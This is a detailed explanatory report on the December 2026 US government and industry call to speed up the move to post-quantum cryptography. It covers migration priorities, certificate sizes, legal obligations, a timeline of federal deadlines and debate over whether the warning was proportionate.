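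The agency turns on the hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024 in its TLS settings. The key exchange grows from 130 bytes to 3,330, counting both directions. For a month, the gateway also accepts old connections while staff replace the 200 laptops. The agency then turns off the old options.

The laptops' VPN software doesn't support ML-DSA yet, so the agency creates a new P-384 root certificate authority as a stopgap and installs its certificate on every laptop. It also orders signing equipment for an ML-DSA-87 root.

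The agency gets a P-384 certificate for the gateway and has the VPN software it distributes to laptops re-signed under the new authority. It then removes the old P-256 root from the laptops, after which a forged P-256 certificate no longer works against them. A year later, after an update to the VPN software, it repeats the process with ML-DSA-87.

The table counts the public keys and signatures in one connection. The gateway sends two certificates, its own and the issuing authority's, each with one key and one signature. It also signs a record of the exchange.

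| Stage | Key exchange | Two certificates | Signature on the exchange | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 130 | 258 | 64 | 452 |
| New TLS settings | 3,330 | 258 | 64 | 3,652 |
| P-384 certificates | 3,330 | 386 | 96 | 3,812 |
| ML-DSA-87 certificates | 3,330 | 14,438 | 4,627 | 22,395 |

The last stage needs about 50 times as many bytes as the first, and most of the increase comes from signatures and their keys. A server typically sends about 14,600 bytes before it waits for the other side to confirm receipt. The gateway now sends 20,730 bytes, so each login takes one extra round trip. The extra trip is unnoticeable in an office but adds about 0.6 seconds over a satellite link. On a radio link that carries 9,600 bits per second, the additional bytes would take about 18 seconds. If the laptops also identify themselves with ML-DSA-87 certificates from a similar authority,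 they send another 19,065 bytes. The data sent after login is no larger than before, because AES encrypts it the same way.

The manufacturer offers an update that checks later firmware with LMS. Each signature grows from 256 bytes to 1,020, a negligible increase in a file of many megabytes, and the public key shrinks from at least 256 bytes to 48. But the gateway's read-only code still checks the first loader with RSA-2048, and replacing that check would require new hardware.

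Under triage, the agency keeps the gateway for now. It allows firmware updates only from one locked room, checks each update against the manufacturer's published fingerprint, and lists the gateway in its annual report. It also orders a replacement under a contract that requires LMS in the read-only code. Until the replacement arrives, the gateway can keep new sessions private with ML-KEM, but anyone who can forge an RSA-2048 signature and get into the locked room can still take it over.

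## What are companies and other organizations asked to do?

In their December 2 joint statement, published on the NSA's website, ONCD, the NSA and CISA ask companies to work with the government on upgrading their encryption quickly, but don't tell them what to install or by when. The request is voluntary, because the three agencies have no power to make a bank or a hospital change its encryption. They also promise to support companies in critical sectors in "fulfilling their obligations", which come from other laws, contracts and regulators and vary a lot.

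### Who has to act

| Organization | What already binds it | What could turn the advice into a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agency | The June executive order, the White House budget office's instructions, NIST's mandatory standards | A CISA directive, or a new NIST schedule |
| Government contractor | The terms of its contracts | New contract terms |
| Critical infrastructure company | Its sector's security and privacy rules, which rarely name an algorithm | Action by its regulator |
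| Any other organization | General privacy law and private contracts | Demands from customers, insurers or card companies |

Civilian agencies have the clearest duty, which dates from June. Three days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reported that OMB expected agencies to migrate in phases and submit a plan. The R Street Institute said that an agency that needed the NSA's December advisory to start an inventory had ignored both the order and OMB. The Pentagon was also at an early stage. In November, *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that defense agencies had five years to comply with the order and would start by "spreading awareness".

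What contractors must do depends on their work. A company that runs a system for an agency generally has to follow the agency's rules. Defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings, must protect it with government-certified cryptography. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA aimed its new guidance mainly at national security systems and their contractors. A small supplier of machine parts is more likely to hear about the guidance from the larger company it sells to than from the NSA.

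Regulators of critical infrastructure mostly require "appropriate" protection and leave the choice of algorithm to the company, but NIST's decisions can still affect that choice. Under federal health privacy rules, for example, a hospital doesn't have to notify patients about stolen records that it had encrypted in line with NIST's guidance. If NIST withdrew its approval of an algorithm, a hospital still using it might lose that exemption.

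Most other organizations have received only advice. But since March 2025, the payment card industry's security standard has required many businesses that handle card data to review their cryptography every year and to have a plan for responding to new weaknesses. Experts quoted by Geller on December 3 saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

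### NIST's statement of December 3

NIST's *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* was more specific than the joint statement. NIST wrote that reports from Anthropic and the NSA had shown how badly organizations need the best available cryptography. It affirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and called for two actions "with both urgency and care".

The first request is for organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition they had already planned, starting with high-risk and critical systems. NIST didn't rank systems by algorithm, so a company can't tell from NIST's advice whether to replace RSA or elliptic curves first. It can only rank its systems by how much damage would result if their cryptography were broken.

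The second action, mainly for NIST itself and for cryptographers, is to re-evaluate how long quantum-vulnerable cryptography will remain adequate, because SI is producing better tools for analyzing it. According to Soghoian, NIST added that it was assessing its quantum-vulnerable standards and would soon release a "more aggressive" schedule for retiring them.

That schedule will probably matter more to companies than the rest of the statement. NIST retires an algorithm in two stages. The algorithm is first *deprecated*, which means organizations may still use it at their own risk, and then *disallowed*, which means agencies may not use it to protect their data. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed to deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and to disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035. The elliptic curve P-256 would have kept its full approval until then.

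Private companies don't have to follow NIST's schedule, but their suppliers usually do eventually, because few want to maintain separate products for the government and everyone else. The change can take years. NIST disallowed the hash function SHA-1 for most new signatures after 2013, but the main browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates until early 2017, weeks before researchers demonstrated a practical attack on SHA-1.

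Organizations that need to make a plan before they can accelerate it can use a report NIST published in October on how to do so. *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) describes the report as a guide to putting the existing standards into practice.

### The technology companies' statement

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance on December 2. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* both list these eight companies. The companies posted the statement on social media late that day, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), an Associated Press story.

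The number of companies is almost certainly eight, because Alspach (2026), in *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*, names the same eight as the companies do. Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counted nine. The ninth may be the security company CrowdStrike, which is in the article's topic tags but not on either published list.

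In their two-sentence statement, the companies support moving to NIST's post-quantum algorithms "as soon as possible" and write that they are working to help organizations and governments make the change "across the internet". They don't commit to a date, a product or free help for customers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own target, the first half of 2027.

The list of signatories is more informative than the text. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the main browsers and operating systems. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of the world's computing, and Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of websites. Together they can change the key exchange used for most people's web traffic without customers having to do anything. They have much less control over factory equipment, medical devices and door locks, and no company that mainly makes such equipment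 signed.

UK and Australian agencies also urged faster adoption, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Traffic first

An ordinary organization should start with hybrid key exchange, because it can't take back traffic that someone has already recorded and because key exchange is the easiest part of the migration. Valsorda wrote on December 2 that organizations should already have post-quantum key exchange everywhere. For most websites, the right choice is the combination browsers already prefer, Curve25519 with ML-KEM-768, so that security doesn't depend on Curve25519 alone.

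Adoption of post-quantum key exchange has been fast where a few large companies could change a default. Cloudflare reported in March 2024 that nearly 2% of its TLS 1.3 connections used it. By late October 2025, Cloudflare reported that it protected more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network. The share has probably risen since.

The figure also overstates progress. It counts people using browsers, which update themselves, and leaves out much of the traffic between programs, such as a shop's software sending orders to a warehouse. It covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the customer's own server over a second connection, which may still use a conventional exchange if that server is old. In that case, anyone who records the traffic on the second connection could later read the page.

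A company can check the first connection in a minute. In Chrome, the security panel of the developer tools shows the key exchange for the current page, and "X25519MLKEM768" means the hybrid is on. To check the second connection, the company has to look at its own server's settings or ask its hosting provider.

Stored files need less attention. A laptop disk encrypted with AES and a strong password doesn't depend on public-key cryptography. But some backup and email systems encrypt each file with AES and then encrypt the AES key with an RSA or elliptic-curve key. Anyone who has copied such an archive could read it if they later broke the public-key encryption, as with a recorded web session, and re-encrypting the original doesn't protect the copy.

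### Then signatures and certificates

Signatures come second because an attacker can't use a forged signature retroactively, and because much of the work depends on other companies. For example, a bank can't usefully install a post-quantum certificate on its public website until browsers accept it. In late 2025, no certificate authority that browsers trust by default was issuing such certificates for websites.

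The size of signatures and keys is a large part of the reason. When a browser opens a typical secure page, it receives five signatures and two public keys. One signature covers the exchange, two are in the certificates, and two come from public logs that record every certificate. Together, the signatures and keys take about 450 bytes with P-256 but would take 14,724 with the smallest version of ML-DSA, slightly more than a server typically sends before it has to wait for a reply.

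Google and Cloudflare announced a test of a smaller design, called Merkle tree certificates, in October 2025. The certificate authority collects a batch of certificates, for example about a million, and combines their fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, as in the LMS signatures that the NSA recommends for firmware. It then signs only that last fingerprint. The browser gets the signed fingerprint in advance through its regular updates, so the website sends only the 20 fingerprints that connect its certificate to the signed one, which take 640 bytes. With one ML-DSA key and one signature on the exchange, the total is 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the size of the direct replacement.

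In the meantime, switching a website from a P-256 certificate to an RSA one would do little to protect a company against forgery. A browser accepts a certificate for any website from any authority it trusts, and some authorities sign with P-256 keys. An attacker with the resources to break one P-256 key would do best to break an authority's, and could then impersonate the company whatever certificate it used. Only the authorities and browser makers can prevent this.

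Companies control their internal certificates, such as those for staff laptops and virtual private networks (VPNs), and the keys they use to sign their own software. They can move both to ML-DSA as soon as their products support it.

They can also automate certificate renewal now. Since March 2026, a public website certificate may last no more than 200 days, and the industry's rules will reduce that to 47 days in 2029. A company will then have to renew each certificate about eight times a year, which is impractical by hand for more than a few certificates. Once renewal is automatic, a company can switch to a new kind of certificate mostly by changing a setting before the next renewal.

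### Devices that can't change

Equipment that checks signatures with code that can't be changed comes last because the only complete fix is to replace it, and few organizations can afford to do that early. Until they replace it, they can restrict access to it and monitor it more closely, as the NSA tells its own operators to do.

New purchases shouldn't wait, however. Suppose an electricity company has a million smart meters that each last 15 years, so it replaces about 67,000 a year. If for two more years it keeps buying meters that can check only RSA signatures, it will have about 133,000 new meters with the old problem, and the last of them will stay in service until the end of 2043.

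### What a small firm gets from updates

A dental practice with eight employees has no cryptographers, but its patients' records stay sensitive for decades. Valsorda advised readers who aren't specialists to "make sure you can update things," and updates cover much of what this practice needs to do.

Chrome has used post-quantum key exchange by default since 2024, and Apple turned it on across the iPhone's system software in September 2025. If the practice keeps its computers and phones updated, its staff already use post-quantum key exchange with any website that supports it. If its email, calendar and patient booking run on a large cloud service, the provider will upgrade the servers. Its web host will also supply new certificates, usually without the practice noticing.

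Updates won't cover a VPN box that its manufacturer has stopped supporting, an X-ray machine running an old version of Windows, or records software from a small vendor. For these, the practice has to ask:

- Does the product use ML-KEM for key exchange, and if not, which version will, and when? The practice should ask for the algorithm by name, because "quantum-safe" on a brochure could mean anything.
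- Will our model get that version, or do we have to buy a new one?
- Is the data protected the whole way, including between the vendor's servers and its backups?
- How does the product check that an update is genuine, and can the vendor change that method after we've bought it?
- How long will the vendor provide security updates?

Even a disappointing answer, such as "next summer, for models sold since 2023", is useful because the practice can plan around it. If a vendor doesn't understand the first question, it probably hasn't begun. The practice should also put the answers into its next contract, since it will have little influence over the vendor after signing.

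A dental practice doesn't need to replace working equipment this month. British officials said they did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and the practice is far more likely to lose its records through a stolen password. The upgrade could make the practice less safe if it delays ordinary security updates.

### Being able to change again

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a system's algorithms without rebuilding it. According to the subheading of Otto's article, the real measure of readiness is agility, "not faith in any single algorithm." Experts also raised the topic in *Industry Reactions to AI-Driven Encryption Warnings* (Kovacs, 2026). Agility makes sense as a goal because ML-KEM may need replacing one day too.

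Programmers should put the name of the algorithm in a setting instead of repeating it throughout the code. They should leave room in databases and messages for larger keys, and test a switch to another algorithm before they need one.

Agility can also weaken a system if its owners add algorithms and never remove any. In the 1990s, US export rules limited software sold abroad to weak 512-bit RSA keys. Many web servers still accepted those keys in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them, an attack they called FREAK. The servers also supported much stronger keys, but that didn't protect visitors whose browsers used the weak ones. An organization that turns on ML-KEM should therefore also set a date for turning off the old key exchange.

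### Certification and other bottlenecks

Federal agencies can use ML-KEM only in implementations that have a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the government's current standard for cryptographic software and hardware. To get one, a vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its product, and the laboratory sends the results to a program run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart for review. The process has often taken more than a year.

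With only 16 certified post-quantum implementations in September 2026, the R Street Institute expects contracting officers to have to choose among a handful of vendors, and it sees no sign that certification is speeding up. The figure comes from a consultancy's post, not from NIST, so it is best treated as approximate. Agencies may have had more than 16 products to choose from, because many products can contain the same certified library.

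The shortage became more pressing that month. NIST had scheduled certificates issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on September 21, 2026. After that date, agencies were not supposed to use products with those certificates in new systems. Vendors were therefore recertifying old products and certifying post-quantum ones at the same time, through the same laboratories.

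Certification also makes agility harder. A certificate covers a particular version, so a vendor that fixes a flaw in certified code may have to submit the code again. The agency then has to choose between the certified version with the flaw and the corrected version without a certificate. Hybrid key exchange helps somewhat, because the ML-KEM half doesn't need its own certificate.

Most private companies can ignore the certification requirements and use the ML-KEM in their existing software. The main exceptions are contractors and companies whose customers demand certified products. A defense contractor may therefore have to wait for a product to be certified before using post-quantum key exchange that a small business's website already has.

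Money is another limit. In 2024, the White House estimated that moving the civilian government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Under a faster schedule, agencies would have to spend that money sooner and compete with private companies for the same engineers. The R Street Institute suggests that they treat "immediate" as an instruction to secure budgets, management attention and suppliers' commitments now.

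## How does this differ from earlier US timelines, and why?

For eleven years, US agencies had told people to plan to replace RSA and elliptic curves, always because of a future quantum computer. On December 2, 2026, they added a new reason, that AI companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics. They also asked people to move faster, but did not change any deadline.

### The deadlines before December 2026

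The NSA first announced in August 2015, in *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, that it would start moving national security systems to quantum-resistant algorithms "in the not too distant future". It set no deadline, and nobody had yet standardized an algorithm to move to.

President Biden set the first government-wide target in May 2022 in the White House's National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10), *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing*. He wanted agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk "as is feasible by 2035". Moving too early was also a danger then, so he barred civilian agencies from buying commercial post-quantum products for operational use until NIST had finished its first standards.

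Biden also gave NIST 90 days after publishing those standards to propose a schedule for retiring the old algorithms, with the aim of moving as many systems as possible off them within ten years. NIST published the standards in August 2024 and its proposal, a draft called IR 8547, that November. The ten-year aim probably explains why the draft would disallow RSA and elliptic curves after 2035.

Congress turned part of this into law in December 2022. The statute, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Inventory of cryptographic systems; migration to post-quantum cryptography*, requires agencies to list their vulnerable systems and plan to migrate them, but it sets no deadline for finishing. The later dates come from presidential orders and agency policies, so the executive branch could bring them forward without Congress.

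The NSA's schedule for national security systems was tighter. CNSA 2.0, published in September 2022, set dates after which only the new algorithms would be acceptable for each type of equipment: 2030 for firmware signatures, routers and virtual private networks, and 2033 for most other types, including browsers, servers and operating systems. In 2024 and 2025, the NSA and the committee behind Policy 15 added three general dates, allowing exceptions. New purchases must comply from January 1, 2027. Equipment that cannot support the new algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and systems must use those algorithms by the end of 2031.

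The rules for civilian agencies briefly became looser. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144. It told agencies to adopt post-quantum key exchange as soon as practicable once their network products supported it, and to ask for post-quantum support whenever they bought a type of product for which CISA had listed that support as widely available. Trump removed both instructions that June with Executive Order 14306, but kept the list, which CISA had to publish by December 1, 2025. CISA released it on January 23, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley. Trump also kept a January 2, 2030 deadline for supporting TLS 1.3, the protocol version that post-quantum web connections need.

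Trump tightened the rules again on June 22, 2026 with Executive Order 14412. Under its main deadlines, agencies must move their designated high-value assets and "high impact" systems (those where a security failure could do severe damage) to post-quantum key exchange by December 31, 2030, and to post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031. National security systems are exempt. Trump also ordered regulators to propose a rule that would require certain contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

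The order gave the White House budget office (OMB) 90 days to issue instructions, and OMB issued them within two days. Its memo M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), gave agencies 120 days, until October 22, to submit plans. It divided the work into five phases: planning until 2027, trials and early migrations until 2028, key exchange on priority systems by 2030, signatures on those systems in 2031, and all remaining systems by 2035.

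These dates led to conflicting news reports in December. Otto wrote that the order had moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin wrote that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The order doesn't mention 2035. OMB kept 2035 for the remaining systems but moved Biden's goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible up to 2030. The government had therefore brought its target for the most important systems forward by four or five years before it said anything in public about AI discoveries.

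The table lists these documents, with the two December texts at the end.

| Date | Document | Audience | Deadline | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | NSA notice | Users and vendors of national security systems | None | Progress in quantum computing research |
| May 2022 | NSM-10 | Federal agencies | As much risk as feasible removed by 2035 | A future quantum computer |
| September 2022 | CNSA 2.0 | National security systems | Only new algorithms by 2030 or 2033, depending on equipment | A future quantum computer |
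| November 2024 | NIST's draft IR 8547 | Users of NIST's standards | 2,048-bit RSA deprecated after 2030, all RSA and elliptic curves disallowed after 2035 | A future quantum computer |
| 2024 and 2025 | Updates to CNSA 2.0 and Policy 15 | National security systems | January 1, 2027 for new purchases, end of 2030 for removing incapable equipment, end of 2031 for general use | A future quantum computer |
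| January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 | Federal agencies | New key exchange as soon as practicable, TLS 1.3 by January 2, 2030 | A future quantum computer |
| June 2025 | Executive Order 14306 | Federal agencies | TLS 1.3 by January 2, 2030 | A future quantum computer |
| June 22, 2026 | Executive Order 14412 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Priority systems: key exchange by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | A future quantum computer |
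| June 24, 2026 | OMB memo M-26-15 | Civilian agencies | Plans by October 22, 2026, remaining systems by 2035 | A future quantum computer |
| October 1, 2026 | NSA release | National security systems | The 2027 and 2030 dates in Policy 15 | Quantum computers |
| December 2, 2026 | Joint statement | Industry and government | None | AI companies' discoveries and the pace of AI |
| December 2, 2026 | NSA release | National security systems | No new date | AI companies' discoveries and quantum computers |

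### What changed on December 2

The NSA's releases of October 1 and December 2 are the best comparison because the same agency wrote both, nine weeks apart, for largely the same audience. In October, the NSA gave quantum computing as the only threat, but in December it named the companies' discoveries first and then the "existing concerns about quantum computing". No other publicly known change between the two dates was as large, so the discoveries are the most likely reason for the new message. However, the NSA may already have known about them in October, because the companies have said only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months".

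The description of the threat was no more alarming in December than in October. In the October release, the NSA's Morgan Stern called the quantum threat "an existential threat to the digital ecosystem", which is stronger than December's "significant threat". The NSA had already written in October that adversaries were recording encrypted traffic to read later.

The NSA's advice became more urgent between 2023 and 2026. In August 2023, the NSA, CISA and NIST advised organizations to prepare for quantum computers. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, called the transition "a long-term intensive community effort", according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA, NIST factsheet addresses migration to post-quantum cryptography*. He added that organizations should start now instead of waiting until the last minute. By December 2026, the NSA was advising operators to "immediately accelerate".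 It had told vendors in 2022 to begin moving firmware and software signatures immediately, but the December 2026 advice covered the whole transition.

The joint statement's wording on pace is less unusual. The agencies asked industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously", the same word Biden used in NSM-10 for the plans he wanted from agencies. But the joint statement's reason for upgrading departs further from earlier policy than the NSA release's does. It cites the rapid development of AI rather than quantum computers.

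Unlike earlier notices, both December texts also credit private companies with the discoveries behind the warning. The government based the earlier notices on its own judgment of where quantum research was heading, which outsiders could compare with published results. The mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and that he was fairly surprised to see it.

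The new source also gives the government less control over timing. If only the NSA knows of a weakness, it can decide when to warn people. Once two companies have found weaknesses using the kind of models that others are also building, the NSA has to assume that more people will find them. This would be true whether the NSA first learned of the weaknesses from the companies or had known about them for years. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say which.

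No legal deadline changed on December 2. The NSA told operators to prioritize CNSA 2.0, which already had its own dates, and Otto notes that the advisory appeared 30 days before the purchasing rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rule is slightly weaker than Otto's statement that new acquisitions "must use" quantum-resistant algorithms. In October the NSA wrote that new systems must be "capable of supporting" them, so an agency could install a router in January that can run ML-KEM but leave it set to use P-384.

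The joint statement's claim that the administration had "further accelerated this effort" since June is hard to match with any published date. It could refer to how quickly OMB issued its memo, to more meetings with companies, or to unpublished instructions. NIST had promised a faster schedule for retiring old algorithms, but had not published it by December 4.

Several steps that Trump ordered in June are due 180 days later, on December 19, 2026. By then, regulators must propose the contractor rule, NIST must revise its certification process to make it faster, and the NSA must send the President its first annual report on the migration of national security systems. If these appear on time, readers could easily mistake them for a response to the discoveries. The upcoming report also gave the NSA an ordinary reason to press operators for progress in December, but it doesn't explain why the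 agency mentioned the AI companies.

### Did the June order already cover classical attacks?

In the opening section of Executive Order 14412, Trump explained the policy only by the danger from large quantum computers. The White House fact sheet likewise presented it as a way to stay secure "as quantum technology evolves". The order's title refers more broadly to "advanced cryptographic attacks". A US government editorial about the order, VOA's *Securing the U.S. Against Cryptographic Attacks*, defines such an attack as a method for breaching encryption, without mentioning quantum computers.

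The order does mention classical attacks in its definition of post-quantum cryptography, which covers algorithms designed to resist "both a quantum computer and a classical computer". Biden had used a similar definition in NSM-10. The definition describes the replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, which must resist both kinds of attack to be useful, so it is not evidence that either president expected a classical attack on the existing algorithms.

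Two other provisions go slightly further. Trump ordered regulators to propose that contractors' programs for receiving reports of security flaws also cover cryptographic ones, such as missing encryption or algorithms that NIST hasn't approved. This would have helped little with a weakness in P-256, which NIST had approved. OMB also told agencies to make their systems able to switch algorithms easily, because of the quantum threat and "any future cryptographic vulnerability".

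The deadlines apply whether the threat is classical or quantum. An agency that replaces an elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM by 2030 is protected from both kinds of attack on the curve, so the June order already required the right remedy for the new problem, at least for priority systems. The R Street Institute made a similar point about the NSA's advice, writing that the steps are the same no matter how urgent the disclosures make them.

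The timing is less certain. OMB reasoned that steady progress might produce a capable quantum computer "in the coming decade", and a 2030 deadline looks reasonable on that assumption. But that assumption doesn't help estimate how soon someone could exploit a weakness that already exists.

### Why the cause matters

Outsiders can partly follow progress in quantum hardware because the companies that build quantum computers publish their machines' sizes and error rates, partly to attract investors. Researchers compare these figures with estimates of what breaking RSA would take. This gives imperfect warning, because a government could build a machine in secret and a better algorithm could suddenly reduce the size needed. Still, designing, building and testing a very large machine would probably take years.

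A mathematical advance can arrive with no warning at all. In July 2022, NIST chose a post-quantum candidate called SIKE for another round of evaluation. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The basic design had been public for eleven years, and they used a theorem from 1997. Nobody following hardware would have seen it coming. (The episode also supports Biden's decision two months earlier to stop agencies from buying such products before NIST had finished.)

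A method is also easier to steal or copy than a machine. A government that stole the design of a quantum computer would still have to build it, but to use a stolen classical attack it would need only the document and enough ordinary computers. If the attack required little enough computing power, criminals could be using it within days of a leak.

#### Mosca's inequality

A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how much the date of an attack matters. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until an attack is practical. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will become readable while it still needs protection.

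Suppose an engineering firm's designs must stay secret for three years. It starts migrating in January 2027 and needs four years.

**If the attack comes in January 2035**, *z* is 8, and *x* + *y* is 3 + 4 = 7. The firm sends its last designs under the old encryption in January 2031, and they stop being sensitive in January 2034, a year before anyone can read them. The firm could even delay the start of its migration by almost a year.

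If the attack comes in January 2029, *z* is 2 and the firm is five years short. Anything it has sent since January 2026 will still be sensitive when the attack arrives. Even if it completes the migration on the first day of 2027, it cannot protect what it sent in 2026. A faster migration still helps, because an attacker can read only two years of designs while they matter if the migration takes one year, compared with five if it takes four.

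The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years, and for those *x* + *y* is far larger than *z* under either date. With the same four-year migration, an adversary who had recorded everything could eventually read the same messages in both cases. The earlier attack would let the adversary start six years sooner, but the NSA's plan would be unsafe under either date, while the engineering firm's is unsafe only under the earlier one.

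Most signatures, by contrast, need to be secure only when someone checks them, so *x* is close to zero. A four-year migration of signatures would finish four years before an attack in 2035 but two years after one in 2029. The earlier date therefore makes the most difference to signatures and short-lived secrets. Many ordinary companies have only these to protect and could reasonably have planned to wait. Yet the NSA addressed its more urgent release mainly to people whose secrets last much longer.

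In effect, each organization has its own *z*, which depends on who might attack it and what resources they have. A shorter *z* does not put every company in danger, because an attack may be practical only for a few governments that have no interest in a given company's designs. British officials did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the new weakness, so for most businesses *z* probably remains well above zero.

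OMB's instructions include a similar calculation with a fixed date. OMB told agencies to prioritize certain systems if they contain data "expected to remain mission-sensitive in 2030". If a classical attack became practical in 2028, an agency that followed this test could overlook data that stays sensitive until 2029 and leave it exposed.

The inequality is only as reliable as the estimate of *z*. For quantum computers, experts have published estimates and can revise them as the machines improve. For the secret discoveries, the public doesn't know what resources an attack would require and can't predict the next improvement. A planner can only try several dates and see which systems fail under the early ones. This uncertainty is a good reason to start sooner, but it can't justify any particular deadline, which may be one reason the agencies didn't set one.

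### The NSA's unexplained change of course in 2015

The NSA had puzzled cryptographers with a sudden announcement once before. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recount that the agency had promoted elliptic curves for about twenty years before turning away from them. At a standards meeting in December 1995, supporters of RSA were casting doubt on elliptic curves when the NSA's representative left to make a phone call. He returned and announced that the NSA considered the curves secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 the agency paid $25 million to license 26 patents on the technology. In 2005 it published Suite B, a list of recommended algorithms that at first did not include RSA.

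In August 2015, the NSA told anyone who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much money on doing so. The agency first wrote only that "there will be a move" to new algorithms, according to a copy in ianG's *NSA has just recommended that Quantum is a threat*, posted on August 14, 2015. After many questions, the NSA issued a revised version in which it committed to starting the move itself. It was also more negative about elliptic curves, calling them "not the long term solution many once hoped". The new list of algorithms brought RSA back and, without explanation, left out P-256.

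Koblitz and Menezes called this a "sudden change of course". In his blog post *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked why the NSA had decided to "just freak out" and abandon Suite B.

The NSA's stated reason was progress in quantum computing, and it also had a sensible practical argument. A July 2015 committee memo, circulated as *CNSS Issues Memo on Shift to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*, explained that the agencies wanted to spare vendors and customers two major transitions in a short time. The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ* gave the same explanation. The NSA (2021) also cited how long its systems stay in service and how much they cost to convert.

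This explains the advice not to spend money on elliptic curves and the return of RSA. It explains less well why the NSA dropped P-256 but kept P-384, because a quantum computer that could break one would not need to be much larger to break the other. The NSA wrote that larger keys were prudent in the meantime, which may be the whole explanation. But larger keys mainly help against ordinary computers, so some people suspected that the agency knew of a classical attack.

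Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the NSA could break elliptic curves. They had seen no sign in the reports on Edward Snowden's leaked documents that the agency was ahead of outside researchers. They thought it "strains credulity" that the NSA could have found an efficient general attack in the early 1990s that nobody else had found since. They also argued that the NSA would have been foolish to promote a system it knew to be weak, because foreign governments might find the same flaw and use it against Americans.

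The events of 2026 weaken the second of these arguments. If the companies' discoveries concern elliptic curves, as seems likely, outside researchers did miss something important for decades, but that doesn't show the NSA found it first. The argument about American users still has force, since civilian agencies went on using P-256 with NIST's approval after 2015, and a flaw known to the NSA would have left them exposed. The NSA could have accepted that risk to protect a valuable secret, but there is no public evidence that it did.

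The slow progress after 2015 is another reason not to infer too much from the NSA's tone. The agency took seven years to publish a list of replacement algorithms, NIST took nine to finish the standards, and the quantum computer that both were preparing for still didn't exist in December 2026. A sudden change in NSA advice can come from long planning and a budget problem. The December statement has better support, because the companies and a British official have confirmed the discoveries.

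The NSA's December advisory makes an exception for 2,048-bit RSA on some old systems but none for P-256. The 2015 notice also makes that difference weaker evidence of a break than it first appears. The NSA had already written there that large unclassified certificate systems might do better to stay with 2,048-bit RSA for the time being, partly because of tight budgets, so it may have repeated an old exception in December.

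## Was the warning proportionate, and should it have said more?

Some critics found the agencies' December 2 warning alarmist, while others thought people were underestimating a serious danger. They were often answering different questions: when an attack might hurt someone, and when operators need to start preparing. An attack may be years away, but an operator may need to start upgrading this month because the upgrade also takes years.

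### How urgent is it?

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. In an emergency, an organization drops other work and accepts that some systems will go down, while a strategic priority gets money and executives' attention for years. According to Soghoian, Joyce also wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories.

Most of the public evidence fits his description. British officials don't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves until mid-2027 to finish their upgrades. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether they would need that power to run an attack they already have or to find a better one. If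 they already have the attack, a government that stole it and had enough computers might be able to use it soon, and a foreign ministry could reasonably call that an emergency.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute called the urgency "slightly alarmist". He objected that the NSA's headline was more urgent than the advisory itself, whose steps take months to years, and he wanted operators to begin immediately, not finish immediately. But slow work is a reason to start sooner, and Dalton partly accepts this, since he welcomed the added urgency and thought the headline might reach people who believed the transition could wait. His complaint is mainly about wording and is fair, and the NSA could have avoided the problem by writing "begin".

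Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed, and on the evening of December 2 he told his followers on X not to ignore or underestimate the danger. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that he had softened his tone by about 2 a.m. He wrote that "we're not doomed" and that there was time before any techniques came out, but that this was "no longer a drill". By then he differed from Joyce mostly in tone.

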